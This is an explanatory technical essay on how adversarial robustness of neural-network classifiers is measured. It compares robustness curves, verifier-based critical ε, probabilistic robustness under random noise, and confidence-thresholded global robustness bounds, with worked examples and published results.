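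They also proved that there is no upper limit on the number of reversals. For any two finite sets of limits with no value in common, some data and two classifiers exist such that one classifier does better at every limit in the first set and the other at every limit in the second. The proof uses samples on a line. The two classifiers' boundaries are far apart, with one class to the left of both and the other to the right of both, so both classifiers label every sample correctly. A change within these limits can move only left-hand samples over the left boundary and only right-hand samples over the right one. Each group's distances to its nearer boundary can be chosen independently of the other group's, so the curves can cross any number of times.

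Changing the norm can also create or remove crossings. For a linear classifier, moving from l2 to l-infinity multiplies every distance by the same factor, which only rescales the curve horizontally. But the factor depends on the weights, so two classifiers' curves can be rescaled by different amounts. Risse and colleagues give an example in which two linear classifiers' curves cross in l2 but not in l-infinity.

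Evaluation at one limit was still the norm in 2026. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences (networks trained to resist perturbations) by their robust accuracy at a single ε against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, repeated the AutoAttack ranking at ten limits for 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Under l2 changes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking across the ten limits. Under l-infinity changes, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. Not every move is important, because a ranking doesn't show how large the gaps in accuracy are. At the usual l-infinity limit, for instance, the two leading CIFAR-10 defences had robust accuracies of 67.9% and 67.8%.

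The same study ranks defences without requiring a choice of ε. It estimates each defence's curve with several minimum-norm attacks, then defines an ideal defence whose distance for each image is the largest achieved by any defence in the pool. The Defense Optimality Index is the area under a defence's curve divided by the area under the ideal defence's curve. If A and B were the whole pool, the ideal distances would be 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4, with a mean of 3.6. A would score 2/3.6, or 56%, and B 3.22/3.6, or 89%.

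By the area identity, the index is a mean distance, with misclassified images counted as zero, divided by a number that is the same for every defence. It therefore ranks defences exactly as that mean does and hides the same information. *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that the area doesn't show whether a defence is stronger against small or large changes, and advises users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

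The index and the robust accuracy at a fixed limit rank some defences differently. On CIFAR-10 under l-infinity changes, the defence with the highest index, 87.7%, ranks only third at the usual limit of 8/255. Under l2 changes, one defence has a robust accuracy of 70.3% at the usual limit of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for another. Their curves cross at a larger ε, and the second defence has a slightly higher index, 60.4% against 59.5%.

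### The distribution of critical ε

Attacks place the curve too high whenever they miss the nearest boundary. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025), from a research group at Leiden and Aachen, approaches the curve from below. It defines the critical ε of a correctly classified input as the largest perturbation limit at which the prediction provably stays correct. In theory, this is the same as the minimal perturbation. The group searches for it with a complete verifier, a program that, with enough time and memory, either proves an input safe at a given ε or finds a counterexample. They run a binary search over 200 values of ε, in steps of 0.002. If the verifier cannot settle some values, they record the largest value it proved safe.

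They applied this to 12 small networks for handwritten digits. At ε = 0.012, a widely used value, a network listed as "net" had a robust accuracy of 100% and one listed as "relu_4_1024" had 93%. At ε = 0.04 the order was reversed, with 49% for "net" and 66% for "relu_4_1024". These figures come from proofs for individual images, so a weak attack can't explain the reversal.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the critical values follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Each test used at most 100 images per network, so this is modest evidence. The pattern did not hold for most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained to resist attacks. The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly.

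A distribution doesn't show which inputs are fragile. Bosman and colleagues compared how different networks rank the same images by critical ε. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. For "net" and "relu_4_1024" it was only 0.13 on test images. Two networks with the same distribution could therefore fail on quite different inputs, which would matter to a user who cares more about some inputs than others.

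Kielhöfer and colleagues reduce the distribution to a single number called the robustness margin. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate σ, and the margin is the largest ε at which no more than that share of correctly classified inputs fails. With σ = 5%, A's margin is 2 and B's is 0.1. With σ = 20%, A's is still 2 but B's is 4, so the ranking now depends on the choice of σ instead of ε. Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that σ is easier to choose, since engineers routinely set acceptable failure rates but seldom know what size of perturbation a classifier should withstand. In tests on three digit-recognition networks, they needed about 100 critical values to identify the more robust of two networks reliably if they assumed a log-normal distribution, and at least 200 if they did not. This reduction is doubtful for networks trained to resist attacks, because the log-normal assumption often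 fails for them.

Proofs also require a lot of computation. For the 12 networks that classify digits, finding one critical value took an average of about 12 verifier queries and three and a half hours of processor time, with two queries running in parallel. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks, the verifier could not complete any query for 62% of the test images. On one similarly trained network for traffic signs, the average gap between the largest value proved safe and the smallest value with a known counterexample was 0.029, almost as large as the usual limit of 8/255. Certified curves of useful precision were therefore available only for small networks on simple data.

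### Where the usual limits come from

A limit is generally meant to be small enough that changes below it do not alter the correct answer. Bastani and colleagues wanted changes too small to affect how a person would classify the image, and chose 20 of 255 pixel levels. The values that later became customary under l-infinity are 0.1 and 0.3 for handwritten digits and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The denominator is 255 because computers store each colour channel in 256 levels, numbered 0 to 255. This explains why the CIFAR-10 limits are whole numbers of levels, but not why 8 should be the right number. Risse and colleagues knew of no published reasons for the customary values.

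One suggestion is to compare the limit on perturbation size with the distance between classes in the data. In l-infinity distance, the two closest images from different classes were 0.88 apart for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. A limit of 0.3 can make sense for the digits, but for the traffic signs it would allow a perturbation to turn one sign into another.

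The conflict already begins at half the distance between two images with different labels, because their midpoint is then within the limit of both and a classifier can't give it both labels. For the traffic signs, no classifier can be correct and robust on all the images once ε reaches about 0.035, or 9/255. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is just below that ceiling, while the ceiling for CIFAR-10 itself is about 0.135, or 34/255. These ceilings rule out some limits as too large, but they don't help choose between 2/255 and 8/255. They are also based on finite samples, so more images could lower them.

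### One limit or the whole curve

A fixed limit is the right choice when the application supplies one. If an attacker can't change any pixel by more than a known amount, robust accuracy at that amount is the relevant measure, and larger distances are irrelevant. Protecting four samples against changes that can't happen would still raise B's mean. Certifying robustness at a fixed limit also takes much less computation, because each input needs one proof instead of a search over many values.

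The argument that testing a single limit takes less computation is weaker for attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* estimates a whole curve with 4,000 to 12,000 passes through the network per image, while AutoAttack needs up to 7,566 for a single limit.

A customary limit that nobody has justified doesn't have the same authority, and it also gives developers a target. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks trained for a limit of 0.1 change slope at about that value, which a result at 0.1 alone could not reveal. They see the change as a possible sign that training moved the boundary just far enough to pass the test.

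The curve shows robust accuracy at every perturbation limit ε. The mean, frequency, severity and robustness margin can all be calculated from it after deciding how to treat misclassified inputs. If one classifier's curve lies above another's at every ε, the ranking doesn't depend on ε, and the higher curve also has the higher mean. If the curves cross, someone has to decide which perturbation sizes matter.

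That decision doesn't have to rest on a single number. Suppose the largest change an attacker can make is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The expected robust accuracy is then the area under the curve up to 2, divided by 2, which is 100% for A and 81% for B. If the range extends to 3, A's expected robust accuracy falls to 67% and B's stays at 81%. Robust accuracy reported only at ε = 1 would favour A in both cases.

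## How does averaging over random perturbations differ from averaging over inputs?

The average minimal perturbation and robust accuracy both use the most damaging change at each input, then average or count over inputs. Inputs can also change without an attacker, for example through noise in a camera's sensor. For such changes, one can also average over perturbations by measuring how often a random one changes the classifier's answer.

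Both procedures are called "average-case". Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2021), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, class the average minimal perturbation as a worst-case measure, because it averages the size of the worst perturbation at each input. They use "average-case" for performance under random noise. Perturbations and inputs can each be averaged or taken at their worst, independently of each other, so there are four combinations. The figures below are for the classifier with five samples between −5 and 5, with perturbations of size at most 1. The random perturbations are uniform between −1 and 1.

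| | Worst perturbation at each input | Random perturbations at each input |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the samples | Average minimal perturbation (2.1); robust accuracy at ε = 1 (60%) | Average share of perturbations that leave the class unchanged (95%) |
| Worst input in the region | Region-wide bound (0) | Smallest such share at any input (50%) |

Under random noise, only the sample at 0.5 can change class, and only when the noise is below −0.5. It keeps its class for 75% of noise values and the other four samples keep theirs for 100%, so the mean is 95%. Robust accuracy counts the sample at 0.5 as a complete failure, along with the one at −1, which only a change of exactly 1 can move across the boundary. In the bottom row, an input right next to the boundary crosses it half the time, however small the noise is. Inputs near the boundary therefore determine the worst case over the region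 in both columns.

### Why random noise has to be larger

In one dimension, half of all random perturbations point towards the decision boundary, but in an image with hundreds of pixels, almost every direction is nearly parallel to it.

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, suppose that the noise is Ru, where R is its l2 size and u is a random direction of length 1. Only the component of u along w changes the score. Call this component u₁, counted as positive towards the boundary. The class changes when

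R u₁ > Δ(x)

The squares of the d components of u add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same mean, so the mean of u₁² is 1/d and u₁ typically has a size of about 1/√d. Noise of size R therefore moves the input only about R/√d towards or away from the boundary. To cover the distance Δ, the noise must have a size of about √d Δ.

The chance of crossing follows from the distribution of u₁, which in high dimensions is close to a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d. Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. Noise then changes the class with probability p when its size is

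R ≈ √d Δ / z

A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784, so √d is 28. A 1% chance of crossing the boundary requires an R of about 12Δ (z = 2.33), and a one-in-a-million chance still requires about 5.9Δ. At R = 28Δ the chance is only 16%, and more noise cannot raise it above one half, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the result to other norms. When the noise is uniform within an l-infinity limit and Δ is an l-infinity distance, the factor √d becomes ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, up to a constant. High dimension therefore protects a classifier from noise only if its decision depends on many of the dimensions. The ratio equals √d if all the weights have the same size, and is about 0.8√d for weights in a random direction. It falls to 1 if the classifier uses a single pixel,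 because noise in the other pixels then has no effect.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the factor √d still holds, up to constants, if the curvature is small enough. They also analysed a case between random noise and a worst-case attack, in which a subspace of m dimensions is chosen at random and an attacker then picks the best perturbation inside it. The perturbation must have size about √(d/m) Δ, so an attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs one about ten times the minimum. On four image networks, the average size they measured was within 10% of this prediction for every m from d down to d/100.

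Rounding an image's colours acts much like adding uniform noise. Franceschi and colleagues used their formula to predict how coarsely one can round before a network's classification changes. For most photographs they tested, a large network's classification stayed the same with only three bits, or eight levels, per colour channel.

### Allowing a set share of failures

Local robustness requires every perturbation within the limit to leave the class unchanged. Probabilistic robustness allows a share ρ of them to change it:

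P( class(x + r) ≠ class(x) ) ≤ ρ

where r comes from a chosen noise distribution. With noise between −1 and 1, the sample at 0.5 fails for 25% of perturbations, so it satisfies the condition at ρ = 30% but not at ρ = 10%. Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, score a classifier by the share of inputs that satisfy it. At ρ = 10% the five-sample classifier scores 80%, although its average over all noise and samples is 95%.

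The result depends on the distribution of the noise as well as its size. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when the distribution is unknown. Wang and colleagues argue that the distribution need not model real noise exactly, as long as it covers the changes that matter. In their tests on handwritten digits, a network trained with heavy-tailed noise also performed reasonably well under uniform noise.

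Random sampling is enough to estimate the share of perturbations that change the class at one input. If 1% or more of perturbations changed the class, 299 random ones would all leave it unchanged less than 5% of the time. A run of 299 without a failure therefore shows with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%, whatever the number of pixels or the size of the network. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, turned this reasoning into a statistical test whose error probabilities the user chooses, and ran it on networks with more than 100 layers. But they also proved that deciding exactly whether the share is below a given threshold is PP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP.

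Supporting a claim that a share is below one in a million in the same way takes about three million samples. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists faster estimators for such small shares. One of them, adaptive multi-level splitting, breaks a rare failure into a chain of likelier steps towards the boundary and multiplies their probabilities. An average over a large data set is easier to estimate. Wang and colleagues found that one noisy copy of each input was often enough, because the errors at individual inputs cancel out.

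### Training for noise and training for attacks

The simplest training method, which follows from the definition, is to add fresh random noise to each training image and otherwise train as usual. Wang and colleagues do this, and it takes no extra compute. Robey and colleagues draw several noisy copies of each image and train on those with the highest losses. A 2025 method, AT-PR, runs an attack from several starting points and trains on the failure surrounded by the widest region of other failures, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses the worst perturbation the attack finds.

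*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models. These are some of its results for one architecture on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, with a limit of 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct under noise of 0.03 | Correct under noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
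| Random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Noisy copies with the highest losses | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 68.3% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| Worst perturbation found | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| Attacks, with a penalty on changed outputs | 81.5% | 49.1% | 99.5% | 94.5% |

The last three networks rank in opposite orders under attack and under noise. AT-PR is the best of the six under noise but the weakest of those three under attack. But the three differ little under noise, and all do far better than the noise-trained networks at the larger noise level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods.

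That conclusion depends on which images the score includes. The noise columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, whereas the AutoAttack column covers all images. Multiplying the noise scores by ordinary accuracy gives a rough score over all images, ignoring the few misclassified images that noise corrects. At 0.03 this score is 93.3% for training on random noise, 92.6% for ordinary training, 86.1% for AT-PR and 83.5% for training on the worst perturbation. Noise training now ranks first, and ordinary training also beats all the attack-trained networks. At 0.12 the attack-trained networks lead either way.

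Wang and colleagues, who count all images, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. With noise of up to about 8/255, test accuracy was 92.4% for a network trained on such noise, 89.4% for an ordinary network and 88.1% for an adversarially trained one. Under attack at the same limit, these networks scored 0.2%, 0.0% and 40.1%, respectively. With noise about three times as large, the adversarially trained network reached 86.1% and the network trained on the smaller noise 76.0%, but a network trained on the larger noise reached 89.9%. A user who expects mild noise and no attacker would lose accuracy by choosing adversarial training.

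More recent work still finds a conflict between robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) generates perturbed images with noisy gradient steps and gives those with the highest losses less weight in training. On a CIFAR-10 network, 80.6% of random perturbations at the largest noise level left the answer correct, compared with 77.0% under standard adversarial training, but accuracy under a gradient attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%.

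It is unclear how much the weighting contributes. It comes from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, but the practical version uses weights of exp(−β × loss), with β = 0.001 as an example. At that value, two images whose losses differ by 5 would have weights only half a per cent apart. Removing the weights lowered the score at the largest noise level by 0.8 to 3.1 points in three tests and made almost no difference in a fourth.

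### Sensor noise, tolerable risk and attackers

The case for the probabilistic measure is strongest when nobody chooses the perturbation. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans, with noise that varies between hospitals' machines. Suppose the network withstands every perturbation on 80% of scans, but random noise causes a wrong diagnosis half the time on the rest. It would then be right 90% of the time. A network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall would misdiagnose fewer patients, even if it withstood every perturbation on far fewer scans.

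Engineers also rarely require a failure probability of zero. Zhao points out that safety standards set acceptable failure rates according to how critical a system is, and that engineers can use a measured share of failures to check a system against these rates, which requires more than knowing that a harmful perturbation exists. Huang and colleagues add that perfectly safe regions are often too small to be informative. They cite a result in which more than 90% of the regions tested around ImageNet photographs contained a failure when perturbations were limited to 2/255, and a raindrop on the lens can change an image by much more than that.

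A tolerance can also make learning easier. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that for some classes of problems, any positive tolerance ρ is achievable with as much data as ordinary learning needs and almost no loss of accuracy. By contrast, robustness to every perturbation can require an arbitrarily large sample. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the attack-trained network's accuracy fell from 67.3% on training images to 40.1% on test images under attack, but only from 96.3% to 88.1% under noise of the same size.

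None of this helps against an attacker, who does not sample at random. For the linear classifier with 784 pixels, a random perturbation of size 2Δ crosses the boundary with probability below 10⁻⁴⁸, so no feasible number of samples would reveal a failure. An attacker who knows w can cross the boundary with a perturbation just over half that size. The networks trained on random noise in *PRBench* show the same gap, scoring 99.1% under mild noise and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Zhao therefore associates adversarial robustness with security and probabilistic robustness with safety.

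Conversely, if no perturbation within a limit changes an input's class, then no noise within that limit does either, so every locally robust input has a failure share of zero. If an input is not locally robust, failures may be common or rare.

Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, measure this while still using an attack. They draw a random direction, find how wide an angle around it the attack must search to succeed, and average this angle over many directions. A wider angle suggests fewer harmful perturbations, unless these are concentrated in a few directions. By this measure, most defences already defeated by stronger attacks had not reduced the number of harmful perturbations. Training on more varied images did reduce it, even without adversarial training, but too little to raise accuracy under attack.

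## Why does a bound over the whole input region need a confidence threshold?

The region-wide bound is zero for the example classifier on the numbers from −5 to 5, and for every classifier that assigns at least two classes within a connected region (a region in one piece).

To prove it, let a and b be two inputs in different classes, and suppose that the region contains the straight line between them. The midpoint can't share its class with both. Together with either a or b, it therefore forms a pair in different classes at half the distance. After n halvings, the two inputs still have different classes and their distance is

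‖a − b‖ / 2ⁿ

which eventually falls below any positive ε. From −3 and 2 in the example, the midpoint −0.5 is negative, which leaves −0.5 and 2. The next midpoint, 0.75, is positive and leaves −0.5 and 0.75. Ten halvings reduce the distance from 5 to about 0.005.

If the line from a to b leaves the region, a chain of inputs can replace the line. As long as the region is connected, a finite chain always links a to b in steps shorter than ε, and the class must change on at least one step. The argument doesn't depend on any property of the classifier, so it applies to decision trees as well as neural networks, however they are trained.

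Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the same result. They fit a linear classifier to five numbers and find its boundary at about 0.6946, which is 0.0054 from the training input 0.7. The classifier withstands any change below 0.0054 at the training inputs, but at the boundary even the smallest change can alter its output. They conclude that a verdict of "robust" based on sampled inputs is necessarily wrong. That is correct if the verdict is about every input, but a proof of local robustness at 0.7 still holds for that input.

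Pairs of this kind also occur in practice. For the 2025 version of the paper, Izza and Marques-Silva searched five neural networks for two inputs in different classes within a given l-infinity distance of each other. They found such pairs in three networks even at a distance of 0.001, and the search ran out of time on the other two.

### When inputs change in steps

Some inputs can't be arbitrarily close together. For example, if the distance between two copies of a form with three yes-or-no questions is the number of answers that differ, copies that aren't identical are at least one answer apart. If a classifier rejects the form with three noes and accepts the one with three yeses, changing the noes to yeses one at a time must flip the decision at some step. The forms just before and after that step differ in a single answer but receive different decisions.

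The same reasoning works for any number of features, provided that every combination of values is a valid input. Every classifier passes if no feature may change, and every non-constant classifier fails once one feature may change. For a stored image, the smallest step is one grey level in one pixel, so a non-constant classifier must give different labels to some pair of images that differ only by that step. The bound in these cases is the smallest change that the format allows, rather than zero.

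### Setting aside inputs near the boundary

A useful bound has to leave some inputs out, and a confidence threshold is one way to choose them. If the logits vary continuously, the gap between the two highest is small near the decision boundary, so requiring a minimum gap excludes a strip on either side. If the gap also has a Lipschitz constant, the minimum gap divided by that constant is a lower bound on the minimal adversarial perturbation for every remaining input.

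This argument requires the logits to be continuous. Suppose the positive logit jumped from −5 to 5 at x = 0 while the negative logit stayed at 0. Confidence would be 99.3% even arbitrarily close to the boundary, so no threshold below that figure would give a positive bound.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, include only inputs whose class is at least α times as probable as every other class. With α = 1.1, they would leave out an image that a network labels "5" with a probability of 0.35 and "0" with 0.34. They look for the largest l1 bound below which fewer than k other classes can become at least as probable as the original one. Setting k = 1 gives the ordinary region-wide bound.

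Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen require the gap between the highest score and the next to be at least δ. They fix the permitted perturbations and compute the smallest δ at which none of them changes the class, so their result is a score gap rather than a perturbation size. For example, they ask how large the gap must be so that blackening a 3 by 3 square in the centre of an image cannot turn a "2" into a "3".

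In 2024, Athavale and colleagues placed the threshold on the softmax probability:

∀ x, x′ ∈ R : ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ ⇒ class(x) = class(x′)

This is a one-sided threshold, because only x has to exceed it. In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues added a two-sided version, which also requires conf(x′) > τ. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60%. With τ = 80%, the pair violates the one-sided condition but not the two-sided one. They argue that the two-sided version is sufficient if users reject predictions below τ or have a person check them.

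The versions also differ in what a user can infer from a confident answer. The user sees only the input after any perturbation. Under the one-sided guarantee, x can stand for this altered input, so a confident answer must match the answer for the original. Under the two-sided guarantee, the original might have received a different answer with low confidence. An attacker within the limit can't change one confident answer into another, but may be able to change a low-confidence answer into a different, confident one.

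### Ratio, gap and probability

The different thresholds are easier to compare after conversion to a common scale. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two highest logits, and p₁ and p₂ the corresponding probabilities. Dividing one softmax probability by the other cancels their common denominator:

p₁ / p₂ = exp(z₁ − z₂)

A ratio of at least α is therefore equivalent to a logit gap of at least ln α, for any number of classes.

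The probability p₁ depends on all K logits. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by exp(z₁) gives

p₁ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − z₁))

where the sum covers the other K − 1 classes. If α is the exact ratio between the two highest probabilities, the runner-up contributes 1/α and every remaining class contributes between 0 and 1/α. Hence

α / (α + K − 1) ≤ p₁ ≤ α / (α + 1)

Cheng and colleagues illustrate softmax with logits of −1, 2 and 3. The top two logits differ by 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is e, or about 2.72, and p₁ must be between 0.58 and 0.73. Its actual value is 0.72.

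| Ratio α | Logit gap | Probability with two classes | Lowest probability with ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 52% | 11% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 3.22 | 96% | 73.5% |
| 171 | 5.14 | 99.4% | 95% |

Cheng and colleagues state that α = 25 restricts the analysis to inputs with a probability above 0.95. This is true for two classes, but with three the guaranteed probability falls to 0.926. With the ten classes of their digit example, it falls to 25/34, or 0.735, which occurs when the nine other digits share the remaining probability equally. Guaranteeing 0.95 for ten classes would require α = 171. Setting α = 25 also excludes some inputs with a probability above 0.95, such as one with probabilities of 0.955 and 0.045, whose ratio is 21.

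If the top class has a probability above τ, the gap between the two highest logits must exceed ln(τ/(1 − τ)), because the runner-up's probability can't exceed 1 − τ. Guaranteeing a probability above τ takes a larger gap, ln((K − 1)τ/(1 − τ)), where K is the number of classes. Athavale and colleagues use the smaller gap when they replace the probability condition with a condition on logits, so their proofs cover every input with confidence above τ and may also cover some with lower confidence.

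No conversion can make the probability exact when K is above 2. Athavale and colleagues (2024) derived the maximum width of the range as (K − 2)/(√(K − 1) + 1)², which is 0.17 for three classes and 0.5 for ten. With ten classes, the ratio of 3 in the table allows any probability from 25% to 75%.

With three or more classes, τ should also be at least one half. Two classes can each have a probability of 45% at the boundary between them. A threshold of 40% would then include inputs on both sides of that boundary, and the bound would be zero again.

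### How the threshold sets the bound

In the example with logits x and 0, the logit gap at x is |x|. Confidence exceeds τ when |x| is greater than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 1.10 at τ = 75%. The nearest input in the other class is just across 0, so the one-sided bound is also 1.10. The two-sided bound requires both inputs to be confident, so the closest pair is near −1.10 and 1.10, and the bound is 2.20. Athavale and colleagues use this classifier with ε = 1.5 to show that the two definitions differ. The inputs 1.1 and −0.4 violate the one-sided condition, but no pair violates the two-sided one.

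Raising τ increases both bounds and reduces the number of inputs that they cover:

| τ | One-sided bound | Two-sided bound | Share of the region above τ | Samples above τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.81 | 92% | 5 of 5 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.20 | 78% | 3 of 5 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.39 | 56% | 2 of 5 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 9.19 | 8% | 0 of 5 |

At τ = 75%, the guarantee leaves out the samples at −1 and 0.5, which are the two most fragile. At τ = 99%, it covers none of the samples, although its bound is more than four times as large.

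If the region is convex, the two-sided bound is at least double the one-sided bound. The class must change at least once along the straight line between two confident inputs in different classes. The first change is at least the one-sided bound away from the first input, and the last change is at least that far from the second. The same factor of two appears in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, where a network that outputs no class within ε/2 of its boundary leaves at least ε between inputs it assigns to different classes.

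### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying both logits by ten leaves every Δ(x) unchanged but makes the logit gap 10|x|, so confidence passes 75% at a distance of 0.11 from the boundary. The one-sided bound falls from 1.10 to 0.11, and the two-sided bound falls from 2.20 to 0.22.

The bound is lower because the guarantee now covers 98% of the region instead of 78%, and the added inputs, which include the two samples it left out before, are nearer the boundary. The classifier is no more fragile than it was. Raising τ to 99.998% would restore the old set of inputs and the old bound of 1.10. Dividing the logits by ten has the opposite effect. No input between −5 and 5 then reaches 75% confidence, so no pair can violate the guarantee at any ε.

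A bound at a fixed τ therefore depends on how steeply confidence rises as well as on where the decision boundary lies. Temperature scaling, a common way to bring a trained network's confidence into line with its accuracy, divides all logits by one constant. This can change the bound without moving the decision boundary, whereas changing a two-class cut-off moves the boundary itself. A threshold on the logit gap has the same problem. If all logits were ten times larger, the smallest safe δ in Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's definition would also be ten times larger.

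A common τ is therefore not enough to compare two networks. One could choose each network's threshold so that the guarantee covers the same share of some reference set of inputs. In the example, covering 78% of the region gives a one-sided bound of 1.10 both before and after the rescaling.

### The trade-off in neural networks

Cheng and colleagues measured the trade-off on a small network that controls a simulated agent. The agent has nine sensors, which detect apples, poison and walls and supply 27 input values, and the network has 15 hidden units. For one of its actions, they obtained these bounds:

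| Ratio α | Logit gap ln α | Bound on the l1 size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 1.7 | 0.53 | 1.27 |

The bound rises about eightfold from the first row to the last, while the required gap rises less than sixfold. In the one-dimensional example, the two would rise in proportion because the gap has the same slope everywhere.

These figures aren't quite region-wide bounds in the usual sense, because Cheng and colleagues set k = 2 in their experiments. They count a failure only when two other actions score at least as high as the original one. A single action can outscore it at a smaller perturbation, so the bound for an ordinary change of class may be smaller.

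Bounds from different networks are even harder to compare. For two networks that make driving decisions, Cheng and colleagues report a bound of 69.9 at α = 78 and one of 0.81 at α = 2.3. They sometimes had to choose a high α to make the computation feasible, which also restricts the guarantee to the inputs that the network classifies most confidently. The networks also have different numbers of input variables, which affects the l1 size of a perturbation.

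The 2026 experiments by Athavale and colleagues show the trade-off with probabilities. One of their networks recognises activities such as walking or standing from 561 sensor values, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. With a limit of 0.001 on the change to each value, they proved both versions of the guarantee at every threshold tested, from 60% to 99%. With a limit of 0.01, they proved the one-sided version only at 99%. For the two-sided version at the same limit, they found a violation at 60%, reached no verdict at 70% or 80%, and proved the guarantee at 90% and 99%.

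The violation at 60% shows that this network can't have a two-sided bound of 0.01 at such a low threshold. Where verdicts are missing, the program ran out of time or memory, so the guarantee may still hold there.

### Guarantees that cover no inputs

A network that is never confident satisfies the definition at any ε, because it has no confident answers to change. In the one-dimensional example, the highest confidence is 99.3%, at −5 and 5, so with τ = 99.5% one could prove that no change of any size alters a confident answer.

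A result in the 2024 paper by Athavale and colleagues may be an example of a guarantee that covers no inputs. They trained a network to classify credit applicants as good or bad risks. They found violations at confidence thresholds below 70%, but describe the network as robust at all input distances once confidence is at least 75%. If this is literally true, no input reaches 75% confidence, because one that did would force all other inputs into its class, and the violations at lower thresholds show that the network uses both classes. However, they tested only distances from 0.001 to 1, so the statement may not extend to the whole region.

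Athavale and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. They reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, because its confidence doesn't match its accuracy, and they leave correcting such mismatches to calibration research. Their reply is a reason to want a better network, but a user can't determine from it whether a particular proof covers any inputs.

In their 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues also look for a witness, an actual input above the threshold, by testing the centres of the sets of inputs that their program analyses. They found witnesses for every benchmark except a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, so the proofs for that network may hold only because no input exceeds the threshold. Cheng and colleagues' method reveals this problem directly, because the search for the smallest harmful change has no solution if α is higher than any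 input can reach.

The two-sided guarantee is informative only if at least two classes have confident inputs. In the one-dimensional example, dividing the logits by ten for negative inputs only caps negative answers at 62% confidence, while positive ones still reach 99.3%. At τ = 75%, the one-sided bound remains 1.10, but the two-sided guarantee holds at every ε because no negative input is confident. A witness from the positive class alone wouldn't reveal this.

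Finding one input with confidence above τ shows that the guarantee is not empty, but a guarantee that covers one input in a million is hardly more useful than an empty one. A user would learn much more from the share of test inputs with confidence above τ.

### Confident and wrong

Networks can also give wrong answers with high confidence. If a small change to the input turns one confident answer into a different one, the network violates the condition, and the definition should detect this. Athavale and colleagues found such a case in 2024 in a network that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They adapted the definition to fairness by changing a defendant's ethnicity instead of adding a small perturbation. One such change altered the prediction even though the network had given one of the two answers with 96.9% confidence. They could prove the absence of such reversals only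 for confidence above 99.9%.

Like Δ, the condition doesn't use the true class, so it can't detect confident mistakes. Suppose the correct class for the sample at −3 is positive. The classifier labels it negative with 95% confidence, and the guarantee at τ = 75% means that no change smaller than 1.10 will correct the error.

Athavale and colleagues address mismatched confidence with calibration, which helps only on average. A perfectly calibrated network is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Calibration is also usually measured on data similar to the training data, whereas a guarantee over the whole region includes inputs unlike any in that data.

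### Regions full of noise

For images, the region usually includes every combination of pixel values, and almost all of these combinations look like random noise. A single pair of noise images can therefore determine the bound, even if the network is far more robust on real photographs.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reply that the definition could in theory be restricted to meaningful inputs, but this would require a formal description of them, which generally doesn't exist. They regard the set of all confident inputs as containing the meaningful ones, so a proof for all confident inputs also covers the meaningful ones. A violation may not carry over, because both inputs in it may be noise. A low bound over all images is therefore only weak evidence that a network behaves badly on photographs.

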